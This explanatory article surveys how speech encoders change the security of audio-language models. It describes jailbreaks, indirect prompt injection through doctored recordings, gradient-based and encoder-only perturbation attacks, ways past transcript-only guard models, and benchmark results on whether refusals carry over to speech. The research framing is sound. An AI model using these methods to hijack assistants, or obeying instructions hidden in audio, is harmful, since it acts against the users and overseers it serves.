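# Audio attacks on multimodal language models, and what adding a speech encoder does to their security

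## How language models take in sound, and who might attack them

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input, alone or together with text, and answers in text or speech. Most people encounter these models as voice assistants, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, but users also give them recordings to transcribe, summarise or classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the launch post for its current voice models, reports that more than 150 million people speak to ChatGPT each week, a figure that includes dictation.

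A spoken request can also lead a model to use other software. ChatGPT Voice can search a user's email, add calendar appointments and check financial accounts for duplicate charges, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Voice can now check your email, manage your calendar, search Slack*. Someone who can steer such a model through sound may therefore be able to trigger actions like these, as well as change its replies. How easily they can do so depends a good deal on how the sound reaches the language model, particularly whether it is first transcribed into text.

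### One sentence, two designs

When a user says "Move my dentist appointment to Friday", the microphone records changes in air pressure as a waveform, a long list of numbers. Speech systems commonly keep 16,000 numbers per second, so a three-second sentence like this one becomes 48,000 numbers. Software then cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice holds at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The original Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, takes a slice every hundredth of a second and measures 80 frequency bands, so the sentence becomes a grid of 300 by 80 numbers.

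The audio encoder, a neural network, then turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each summarizing a short stretch of sound. Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors per second, or 150 for this sentence. The vectors carry information about the words, and usually traces of the speaker's voice, the tone and the noise in the room.

The two designs differ after this step. In a cascade, the second half of the speech recogniser converts the vectors into a written sentence, and the language model receives only that sentence, as if the user had typed it. The model then writes either a reply, which a separate speech synthesiser reads aloud, or a tool call, which is a structured command that other software carries out. In this example, the command would go to the calendar. According to OpenAI, the first version of ChatGPT Voice chained three models in this way.

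An end-to-end model takes in sound without first transcribing it. A few layers called an adapter, or projector, map the encoder's vectors into the space of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent words. The language model then processes sound and typed text as one sequence. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that only listen and answer in text from models that generate text along with audio codes, which a synthesiser turns into speech. Either kind may also call tools if the developer has connected it to them.

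### Three ways of joining sound to text

Sound varies continuously, while a language model processes tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, treats this mismatch as the central difficulty in adding audio to a language model. Chen and colleagues sort the solutions into three schemes.

The continuous-feature scheme is the adapter design just described. According to *VOX-KRIKRI* (2025), SLAM-ASR, an early speech-recognition system of this type, extracts continuous features from the speech, shortens the sequence and projects it into the language model's embedding space. The adapter can be a small stack of fully connected layers, a set of cross-attention layers (which let the text positions draw on the audio positions), or a transformer of its own. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, also uses continuous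 features. These features keep fine acoustic and timing detail, but developers must train the adapter to align the audio vectors with the text vectors. The features also keep unwanted detail, so a faint change to the recording slightly changes the vectors, and no step in between rounds that change away.

Discrete audio tokens involve rounding. The system compares each encoder vector with a fixed list of sound codes and passes on only the number of the nearest one. The developer adds these numbers to the language model's vocabulary, alongside the codes for words. If two slightly different sounds are nearest to the same entry, the language model receives the same input for both. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) describes this as giving up precision for compactness. Discrete tokens also make it easier for the model to speak, because it can produce audio codes by next-token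 prediction, just as it produces words. GLM-4-Voice, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, uses discrete tokens.

Rounding to the nearest code makes a model harder to attack but does not secure it. Many small changes to the waveform should disappear in the rounding. The choice of code also changes in jumps, while the usual methods for computing an attack need smooth steps. However, Chen and colleagues found a way to get past the jumps by estimation.

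A hybrid model combines the embeddings of audio tokens with projected continuous features and feeds the mixture, along with the text, to the language model. The usual example is Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio, which uses a quantisation layer to convert continuous representations into discrete tokens and also passes continuous features from a Whisper encoder to the language model. Hybrids aim to keep the efficiency of discrete tokens without losing acoustic detail. They probably also inherit the continuous path's exposure to attack, since a change to the audio that is too small to alter any token can still alter the continuous features.

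### Why developers left the cascade

The first reason was delay. The OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the recogniser, the language model and the synthesiser each had to wait for the one before. GPT-4o, OpenAI's first single-network model for text, images and sound, was much quicker. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time to audio of 320 milliseconds and a best case of 232, close to the pace of human conversation.

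The second reason was that a transcript keeps only the words. "Move my dentist appointment to Friday" is an instruction when said flatly but may be a question when said with a rising, doubtful voice, and the transcript can be the same either way. Uberti and Malkani name tone and pacing among the cues that cascades discarded. Chen and colleagues give lost acoustic information and latency as the motives for the shift.

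Developers also had engineering reasons to replace cascades. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) quotes a customer who removed 23,000 lines of code by doing so. That is a testimonial in a product announcement, but a reduction is plausible because a developer who chains three models has to write the code that handles interruptions and pauses between them. Many companies had built such chains. In May 2026 The Next Web (2026) described the voice agents that businesses had in service as stitched together from separate products for transcription, reasoning and speech. Cascades are still in use, and results on end-to-end models do not automatically apply to them.

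### What went with the transcript

The transcript had provided some security, partly by accident. Developers could inspect it, and a guard model (a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content) could read it before the language model acted on it. An accent, an angry voice or a faint noise under the speech could also affect the language model only by changing the written words, and a changed word would show up in the log.

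End-to-end models lack both properties. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey that includes experiments, observe that harmful prompts read aloud can succeed at high rates, particularly when a system has no transcription stage that can be inspected. The cascade's advantage is limited, though, because the recogniser is itself a neural network that an attacker can fool, and a harmful request that it transcribes perfectly is still harmful when it reaches the language model.

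Developers have since put transcripts back, in a different position. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI's servers derive written messages from the live conversation because the chat display, the analytics and parts of the safety infrastructure still need them. The newest message's wording, and even its speaker, can change as more speech arrives, so the text may settle only after the voice model has begun to respond. The transcript is also a separate interpretation of the audio and is not guaranteed to match the voice model's. If a manipulated recording misled the voice model but not the transcriber, the log would contain a harmless sentence.

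OpenAI does not rely on the transcript alone. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs during a conversation. In response to these checks, the system can steer or interrupt a reply or end the call. The card also lists audio-specific perturbations among the things testers tried.

### Voice products in late 2026

ChatGPT has offered three kinds of voice conversation, each from a different generation of design. Standard transcribes the user's speech before generating a response, which makes it a cascade. Advanced processes and generates audio within a single model but waits for the user to stop talking. Live is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's help pages give 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for Standard and Advanced, with users moved to Live automatically. According to the same pages, Live now runs on GPT-Live-1.1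 or GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, depending on the subscription.

Outside developers can buy the same technology. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to them in September 2026 and describes it as one model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together. GPT-Live-1.1 followed on 19 November, according to *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* on the Spanish-language site Diario TI. *OpenAI 开放 GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the whole series handles audio directly. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes an earlier product, GPT-Realtime-2, which can call several tools at once while talking.

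GPT-Live's voice model takes in sound directly, but it can hand reasoning and tool calls to a backend text model that the developer chooses, so the system is not always end to end. With such a pairing, the request to move the dentist appointment would go from the voice model to a text model, which would write the calendar command. That brings back a written stage at which someone could inspect the request. But the voice model would already have interpreted the audio, so an attack that misled it would reach the text model as an ordinary-looking task. The system card says that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. That training helps more with plainly harmful requests than with harmless-looking ones that the user never made.

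Google's Gemini 4 Live, which runs in the Gemini app, is very likely end to end, but this has to be inferred, mainly from its predecessors. Google's documentation page *Gemini 2.5 Flash live preview* lists a model with "native audio" in its name that takes continuous streams of sound and supports function calling, Google's term for tool calls. The Decoder relays Google's claim that the later Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is better at detecting pitch and emotion, which a model that read only a plain transcript could hardly do. For Gemini 4 Live itself, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* reports an initial delay of 0.39 seconds, which suggests a single model but does not prove it. Phonic 1, Grok Voice 3.0 and Eleven Realtime Max compete in the same market, but their places in a performance ranking do not show whether they use a transcript internally.

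### The user as attacker

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker here is the user, who might ask a voice assistant for dangerous instructions, hear a refusal, and ask again with the request placed in a story or spoken in a different voice.

Feng and colleagues write the input to an audio-language model as a pair, *x* = (*t*, *a*), where *t* is optional text and *a* is audio. A user attempting a jailbreak controls both parts. They can rehearse, retry and add typed instructions, and the audio doesn't have to sound natural because they don't need to deceive anyone else in the conversation.

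### The third party as attacker

The other attacker never speaks to the assistant and controls only a recording that someone else will play or upload. He uses it for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model was only meant to process as data. For example, he might alter a meeting recording before an employee uploads it and asks for a summary. The employee, who is the victim, delivers the attack by uploading the file, and the assistant does something other than summarise the meeting.

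Chen and colleagues state the task formally. Let *x*<sub>d</sub> be the original recording and *x*<sub>c</sub> the context, meaning whatever the user says or types. The attacker looks for an altered recording *x̂*<sub>d</sub> such that

$$\text{Behavior}(M(\hat{x}_d, x_c)) = B \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Similarity}(\hat{x}_d, x_d) > \delta ,$$

where *M* is the model, *B* is the behaviour the attacker wants and δ sets how close to the original the altered sound must remain. The attacker can neither see nor change *x*<sub>c</sub>, so the recording has to work whether the user asks for a summary, a translation or the name of the second speaker. The similarity condition is there because the user may be listening. It matters less for software agents that fetch audio from web pages or messages by themselves, which Chen and colleagues count among the realistic targets.

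This is possible because an audio-language model receives instructions and data through one channel. In a voice chat, a single stretch of audio may contain the user's request, the material to analyse, or both, with no firm boundary between them. Safety training is also a poor fit for the problem. An email sent to the wrong person can be free of harmful words, so the model may have no reason to refuse to send it.

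Chen and colleagues follow a common convention in security research and call jailbreaks "direct" prompt injection and the third party's method "indirect" prompt injection. Without an adjective, "prompt injection" usually means the indirect kind.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the waveform would shift the output. Researchers use this calculation to find adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input designed to alter what the model produces. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers. Some attacks fall in between, such as those that need the audio encoder but not the language model behind it. Feng and colleagues call one attack on the encoder "grey-box".

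Chen and colleagues assume that their third-party attacker has white-box access. They defend this seemingly generous assumption by noting that many developers publish their models, or close relatives of the models they sell. That argument is fair for open models and products derived from them, but weaker for a service such as GPT-Live, which OpenAI offers only through its own servers. An attacker targeting such a service must hope for transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model also works on another.

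The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Feng and colleagues define it for jailbreaks as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i)) .$$

Here *n* is the number of harmful requests, *x̃*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th request after the attacker has modified it, and *M*(*x̃*<sub>i</sub>) is the model's answer. *E* is a judge that returns 1 if the answer is unsafe under a stated policy and 0 otherwise. The judge is often another language model, as it was in their experiments. A stricter or laxer judge would give a different rate for the same answers. For prompt injection, the judge checks whether the behaviour *B* occurred, which can be simpler.

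A rate also needs a baseline. When Feng and colleagues had a synthetic voice read out 100 harmful requests to ten open models, with no attack and no defence, the average rate was already 0.071. The number of tries also matters. A "best-of-N" attack generates many variants of a request, and the request counts as broken if any one of them succeeds. Two papers can therefore report the same percentage for attacks that needed very different numbers of tries.

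Researchers report the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system refuses, alongside the attack success rate. They need both because a system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. The benign refusal rate averaged 0.171 across the same ten models before Feng and colleagues added any defence.

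## Why an audio encoder gives attackers more to work with

An attacker who types has to choose each token from a fixed vocabulary, while one who sends sound can adjust every number in the recording. At 16,000 numbers per second, 15 seconds of speech contains 240,000. This freedom is the most familiar reason to think an audio encoder makes a language model easier to attack. Researchers give four others: an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which numbers to change, sound carries more than words, many models reuse the same few public encoders, and a single recording can contain both instructions and data. The evidence for them is uneven, and some apply just as well to images.

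### How small changes add up

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible inputs in pictures and text. MiniGPT-4, an open model that accepts both, gives a picture the same space as 32 text tokens. The pixels can take about 10<sup>362,507</sup> combinations of values, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>128</sup> texts of that length. Audio also allows far more inputs than text. At 16 bits per sample, there are about 10<sup>1,156,000</sup> possible 15-second recordings. Whisper's encoder would turn each into 750 vectors, and 750 words from the same vocabulary allow 10<sup>3,000</sup> texts. Nearly all of those recordings would be noise, but even if the attacker has to stay close to an original, changing each sample by at most 0.001 in either direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, allows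 about 10<sup>435,000</sup> versions.

Having more options doesn't by itself make the useful ones easier to find. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why it helps, using the simplest possible model. Suppose a model makes its decision from a score, which it computes by multiplying each input number *x*<sub>i</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and adding up the results. The attacker may change each input by at most *e*. The best choice is to raise the inputs with positive weights by *e* and lower those with negative weights by *e*, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

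$$\Delta s = e\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = e\,m\,n ,$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

If *e* is 0.001 and *m* is 0.01, then with 100 inputs the score moves by 0.001 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.001. With 240,000 inputs it moves by 2.4, although no single input changes by more than before. If the score were the log-odds that a model complies with a request, a rise of 0.001 would make almost no difference, while a rise of 2.4 could take the probability of compliance from 23 to 77 per cent.

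Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because its individual changes to the score mostly cancel. If all the weights in the example had the same size, random changes of 0.001 would typically move the score by about 0.005, roughly one five-hundredth as much as the calculated changes. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tested random noise as a control on an audio-language model. Under the same amplitude limit as their adversarial perturbation, the noise never produced the target output.

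The figure of 2.4 assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs grows, which may not be true. If training kept the sum of the squared weights fixed instead, the average weight would shrink, and 240,000 inputs would move the score by about 0.05. That is 49 times the effect of 100 inputs, rather than 2,400 times. An attacker also can't use every number in a recording as an independent control, because Whisper's first step reduces the 240,000 numbers to 120,000 energy measurements (1,500 slices of 80 bands), and neighbouring slices overlap. The example therefore explains how an attack can work but doesn't estimate how easy it is to attack a real model.

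*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) directly tested, for images, whether more inputs make attacks easier. It shrank high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes, so that the number of pixels varied while the content stayed the same. At higher resolutions, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. This held across several network designs, including some built to be more robust. Forcing one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any wrong answer, and the gap narrowed as resolution rose. This matters for language models because an attacker usually wants a specific output. The experiment used image classifiers, though, so its results only suggest what would happen with speech.

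### What the linear argument leaves out

Real encoders are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear because designers favour components that are easy to train. They calculated the gradient, meaning how fast the model's error changes with each input value, and moved every value a small step in the direction that increased the error. One deep network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images of handwritten digits. A network of the same kind that had trained on such examples misclassified 17.9 per cent, which suggests that the weakness depends partly on training.

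*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later contradicted the assumption that networks are locally linear. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie in one region where the network acts as a linear function. The paper traced exactly how networks behave along the line between the two images and found that this line crossed many such regions, more than lines in random directions did. The gradient method works even so, and it is still true that many small, coordinated changes can have a large combined effect.

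Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. A classifier learns whatever patterns predict the right label, including patterns that people cannot perceive. For a label *y* of +1 or −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

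$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier choose the right class, but a tiny change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that such features exist by altering images almost invisibly so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, then labelling them with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these images, which all looked mislabelled to a person, classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. The changes that made a classifier see a dog as a cat must therefore have contained real information about cats. If speech is similar, an encoder becomes vulnerable simply by learning to recognise speech well, and separately trained encoders will tend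 to share weaknesses because they learn the same inaudible patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have found the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and don't use predictive features. Another possible cause is superposition. Networks often pack more features into a representation than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and an image classifier that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes it as sufficient but not necessary. The superposition account may be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness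 Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that networks trained to resist attacks drop non-robust features, which leaves them with fewer features to pack.

The most pessimistic account is geometric. It holds that in a space with enough dimensions, nearly every point lies close to a boundary between classes, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs made of *n* numbers between 0 and 1. Take an input from class *i*, and suppose that the classifier assigns less than half of the space to that class. The probability that it either misclassifies the input already, or would change its answer after a change of mean square size γ, is at least

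$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}} ,$$

where *U*<sub>i</sub> is the density of the class at its densest point. A class spread evenly over the whole space has a *U*<sub>i</sub> of 1. For 240,000 numbers, each changed by 0.001, the formula then gives about 0.85, so the great majority of inputs would be open to attack.

But the guarantee disappears once *U*<sub>i</sub> passes about 6.5, and real data are bunched far more tightly than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the space occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution grows, so the bound guarantees nothing. Speech is presumably similar, since almost every combination of 240,000 numbers is noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

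If geometry were the whole explanation for this weakness, no encoder could be secure. If non-robust features are the main cause, a developer can remove much of the weakness but may lose some accuracy. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right, and nearly all the evidence comes from images.

### Gradients and the 2023 attacks on images

The second reason, that an attacker can calculate which changes matter, has stronger experimental support. In a continuous-feature model, every step from waveform to output is smooth or nearly so: computing the spectrogram, running the encoder and adapter, and predicting the next token. A white-box attacker can therefore choose a reply, calculate how likely the model is to produce it, and work backwards to find how each number in the recording affects that likelihood. One backward pass does this for all 240,000 numbers, whereas testing them one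 at a time would take 240,000 runs of the model.

The same calculation works less well for text. It may show that a word's embedding should move in a certain direction, but there is usually no word at the new position, and the attacker can only submit real words. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) gives this as the reason attacks on continuous signals are easier to compute.

Before audio-language models had received much attention, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) began *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by testing two existing text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training, the better attack succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time, compared with up to 61 per cent against a chat model without safety training. To check whether the low rate was due to safety training or to weak attacks, the researchers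 built test problems for which they had already found solutions by brute force. The better attack solved only 11.1 per cent of them, and 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks missed most solutions that were known to exist, their failure against Vicuna was little evidence that the model was safe.

Carlini and colleagues used images to attack four versions of open vision-language models, calculating gradients from the model's output back to the pixels, and had a success rate of 100 per cent. Their test was lenient, since it counted any output that contained the chosen toxic text. Even models that attach an image encoder to a language model in broadly the same way can differ considerably in how easy they are to attack. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the others, although the average image distortions they report differ by a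 factor of roughly three to four and a half.

Qi and colleagues compared the two channels more directly by attacking MiniGPT-4 with images and with text of equal length, using the same objective for both. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still did worse on that objective. They then tried 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each and checked the answers by hand. For disinformation requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 48.9 per cent with an ordinary image to 91.1 per cent with the strongest adversarial image and 68.9 per cent with adversarial text. For requests about violence and crime, the strongest adversarial image raised the share from 50.1 to 87.3 per cent, while adversarial text lowered it to 24.0 per cent. MiniGPT-4 was not well protected to begin with, as it was already answering about half of these requests.

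Qi and colleagues warned that better search methods might narrow the gap, and they soon did, to some extent. Gupta and colleagues describe Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens and can find a single string that works with many harmful requests. Attackers can therefore use text too, but the resulting strings still look unnatural to a reader, whereas a small change to a picture or a recording may go unnoticed.

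In 2023, Carlini and colleagues expected audio to bring new vulnerabilities, and Qi and colleagues conjectured that the same kind of attack would work on audio. Gupta and colleagues later adapted Qi and colleagues' method to SALMONN, an open audio-language model. The argument from gradients thus applies to any encoder that turns a continuous signal into vectors for a language model. It is weaker when the attacker doesn't have the weights, as with most commercial voice products.

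### What a transcript filter never sees

A recording contains more than words. SALMONN's language model receives information from two encoders, one from Whisper for speech and another, BEATs, for sounds in general. BEATs can assign labels such as "snicker" or "drip" to sounds that an ordinary transcript would leave out.

A guard model that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict on every recording with the same words, whether someone whispers them, shouts them or speaks them over music. The language model may respond differently to each version. Once a wording has passed the guard model, an attacker can therefore keep trying it with new voices and backgrounds, without needing gradients, and the guard model will keep letting it through.

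Changing the voice won't get plainly harmful words past a competent filter if the transcript is accurate. Information the transcript leaves out, such as tone, matters mainly when the wording looks harmless or when the only protection is the language model's own tendency to refuse. SALMONN's design shows that the language model receives such cues, but only experiments that keep the words fixed can show whether they make it refuse less often.

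A filter that reads only the user's typed text misses everything in an attached picture, just as it misses speech. But only sound carries a speaker's voice, emotion and timing. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model has to interpret sound as a sequence in time, and that people tolerate different kinds of change in sounds and in pictures. Results about which image changes people overlook therefore don't carry over to audio.

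### Encoders that anyone can download

Training a speech encoder takes a lot of data, so developers often start from a public one. Whisper is the usual choice. Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and Kimi-Audio all use it, although they have different developers and language models. If a company used the same encoder in a product and kept the other parts secret, an attacker could still study the public copy. They could then work out how to alter a recording so that the encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it would for different speech. The language model receives only the vectors, so it should respond as if someone had said the other words.

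Ziv and colleagues showed that gradients from the encoder alone are enough to steer Qwen2-Audio. They argue that shared encoders are therefore a security risk across many products. Their evidence for this second claim is weaker, because Qwen2-Audio is an open model and they tested no closed system. In practice, the attacker would also have to identify the encoder. If the developer had trained it further, the attacker's copy would give only approximate gradients, and the adapter and language model might respond differently to the same vectors.

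The image experiments give some indirect support. Qi and colleagues built adversarial images on one model and tried them on others, reporting the strongest result for each pair. Without an attack, 34.2 per cent of InstructBLIP's outputs were toxic. Images built on MiniGPT-4 raised this to 57.5 per cent, close to the 61.3 per cent for images built on InstructBLIP itself. On LLaVA, images from MiniGPT-4 raised the rate only from 9.2 to 17.9 per cent, while images built on LLaVA raised it to 52.3 per cent. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna as their language model, while this version of LLaVA uses LLaMA 2. Shared components probably help an attack transfer, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect comes from a shared encoder.

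Reusing encoders is a commercial habit that isn't specific to audio. Vision-language models rely in the same way on CLIP, a public family of image encoders. Speech may be distinctive in how many developers have settled on Whisper, so a single well-made attack on its encoder, or hardening of it, could affect many models.

### Instructions and data in one recording

The fifth reason, that one channel carries both instructions and data, also predates audio. A text assistant that reads an email receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. The chat software does insert special markers between turns, and Carlini and colleagues note that someone who can only write messages cannot change them. Images are often easier to separate from instructions, because the user typically types a request and attaches the picture as material to examine.

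In a voice conversation everything arrives as one waveform, so the software has nowhere to put such a marker. An audio channel is worse than an image channel in this respect, and the problem would remain even if nobody could compute an adversarial perturbation.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by accepting instructions only as text and treating every recording as data. This would suit a transcription or summarising tool, but it would rule out voice assistants. It would not be sufficient, either. The models that Chen and colleagues hijacked include Qwen-Audio and Gemma-3n, which they list as limited to audio analysis. Their perturbations make the model write the attacker's instruction into its own reply, and it may then follow that instruction as if the user had given it.

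### Do audio tokens or a transcript help?

Discrete audio tokens take away much of the freedom that a continuous signal gives an attacker. A model with 1,000 sound codes can receive only 1,000 different values at each position, however many recordings are possible. That is fewer than the 10,000 words in Qi and colleagues' comparison, so by that count audio gives an attacker no more options than text. The attacker is even somewhat worse off than someone typing, because they cannot enter a code directly and must find a sound that produces it.

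To estimate gradients through the rounding step, Chen and colleagues replaced the single code with a smooth, weighted mixture of codes when they calculated how to change the audio. They still used the single code when they ran the model. This let them attack discrete models too, although the attack was much less successful on SpeechGPT, which has 1,000 audio tokens, than on discrete models with more than 16,300. They attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's smaller search space. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

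In a cascade, gradients cannot pass smoothly through the written transcript, but the recogniser itself remains open to attack. Researchers showed in 2018 that small changes to a recording can make a recogniser output a phrase the attacker has chosen. Ziv and colleagues point out that changing the transcript in a cascade is enough to influence everything after it. If the recogniser is a public release of Whisper, the attacker has white-box access to the entire first stage.

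A cascade may even be more exposed to attacks written as text, because an accurate recogniser turns a spoken jailbreak back into the same words. Ziv and colleagues argue that such prompts carry over less reliably to end-to-end models, where the encoder's representation varies with the recording. The end-to-end models' advantage can't be large in general, because Feng and colleagues observed high success rates for some harmful prompts read aloud.

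The cascade limits what an attacker can achieve through sound. An attacker who fools the recogniser controls only the text it produces, and so can do only what a person could do by typing.

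## Does safety training done in text carry over to speech?

A cascade gives its language model text, so the refusals that the model learned from text also apply to spoken requests, as long as the transcript is accurate. An end-to-end model usually starts as a text model whose safety training used mostly written examples. The developer then trains it to understand recordings, but this second stage doesn't ensure that the model will refuse a spoken request that it would refuse in writing.

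The published measurements seem to conflict. In the newest comparison, models refuse plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but a study of two older models finds a considerable loss of safety. Models do much worse when the words are harmless and only the voice or the surroundings signal a risk.

### How a refusal could get lost

As a language model processes a request, each layer computes vectors called activations, and these determine whether the model refuses. To simplify, suppose that safety training has taught a model to refuse when its activation vector *h* reaches far enough in some direction *r*. The refusal score is then the product *r* · *h*. If speaking the request instead of typing it shifts the activations by *d*, the new score is

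$$r\cdot h_{\text{audio}} = r\cdot h_{\text{text}} + r\cdot d .$$

Even a very large shift does no harm if it is at right angles to *r*, because *r* · *d* is then zero. If *r* · *d* is strongly negative, the model may answer a spoken request that it would have refused in writing. If it is positive, the model refuses more often in speech and may refuse some harmless requests. Because the direction of the shift matters more than its size, knowing that speech lands in a different region of the model's internal space isn't enough to tell whether safety training carries over.

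Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, examined how Qwen2-Audio represents harmful and harmless requests internally. They took harmful requests from existing text tests, had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request with similar wording, and used a speech synthesiser to read both versions aloud. They plotted the model's activations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a flat plot and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The harmful and harmless points overlapped in the shallow layers and separated at intermediate depth when the requests were typed, but were separate from the early layers onwards when they were spoken.

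The two sets of requests can be distinguished almost from the start, which counts against the idea that the model fails to detect harmful content in speech. But this doesn't show that the difference affects whether the model refuses. The separation may appear early because the audio encoder has already processed the whole sentence before the language model's first layer, while typed words enter as separate embeddings. The result is also weak evidence about audio-language models in general, because it comes from a t-SNE map of one model's responses to synthetic speech, and t-SNE can exaggerate or hide the distances between groups.

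Lin and colleagues made the map to explain why a method borrowed from text models had failed. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes its answer. One of the vectors they tried was the difference between the average activations for harmless and harmful spoken requests:

$$v = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{harm}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v ,$$

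where α sets the strength. It made Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio less safe. Lin and colleagues conclude that the early separation leaves no shared region through which to steer. But adding this vector makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one to the model, which could by itself make an answer more likely. A second vector, which pointed from harmful requests that the model had answered towards those it had refused, doesn't have this problem, and it failed too. A vector derived from written refusals did work on spoken requests, so the refusal behaviour learned in text still seems to be within reach of speech.

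### Plainly harmful requests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *VoxSafeBench* by giving models the same content in three forms: text, clean synthetic speech, and synthetic speech with varied accents, ages and emotions and background sound in 30 per cent of the clips. The tests, in English and Chinese, covered three open models (two of them also in a version that reasons before answering), two Gemini models and GPT-4o-Audio, which does not accept text alone. Tier 1, the first part of the benchmark, contains requests whose words alone reveal the problem.

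The table gives the English results, in per cent, for two kinds of Tier 1 request. A model "refused" a harmful request if it declined or offered only safe help. It "leaked" a credential if it repeated any part of a secret such as an account number or a password.

| Model | Refused harmful request, typed | Refused, clean speech | Leaked credential, typed | Leaked, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
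| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 19.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 66.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0 | not tested | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 81.1 | 82.1 |

Refusal of harmful requests carried over almost completely. The open models' refusal rates changed by at most one percentage point between English text and clean speech, and the Gemini models refused more often in speech than in text. Varying the voice made little further difference. The largest drop from text in either language was in Chinese, where Gemini-3-Flash refused 89.1 per cent of requests in text and 84.7 per cent in varied speech.

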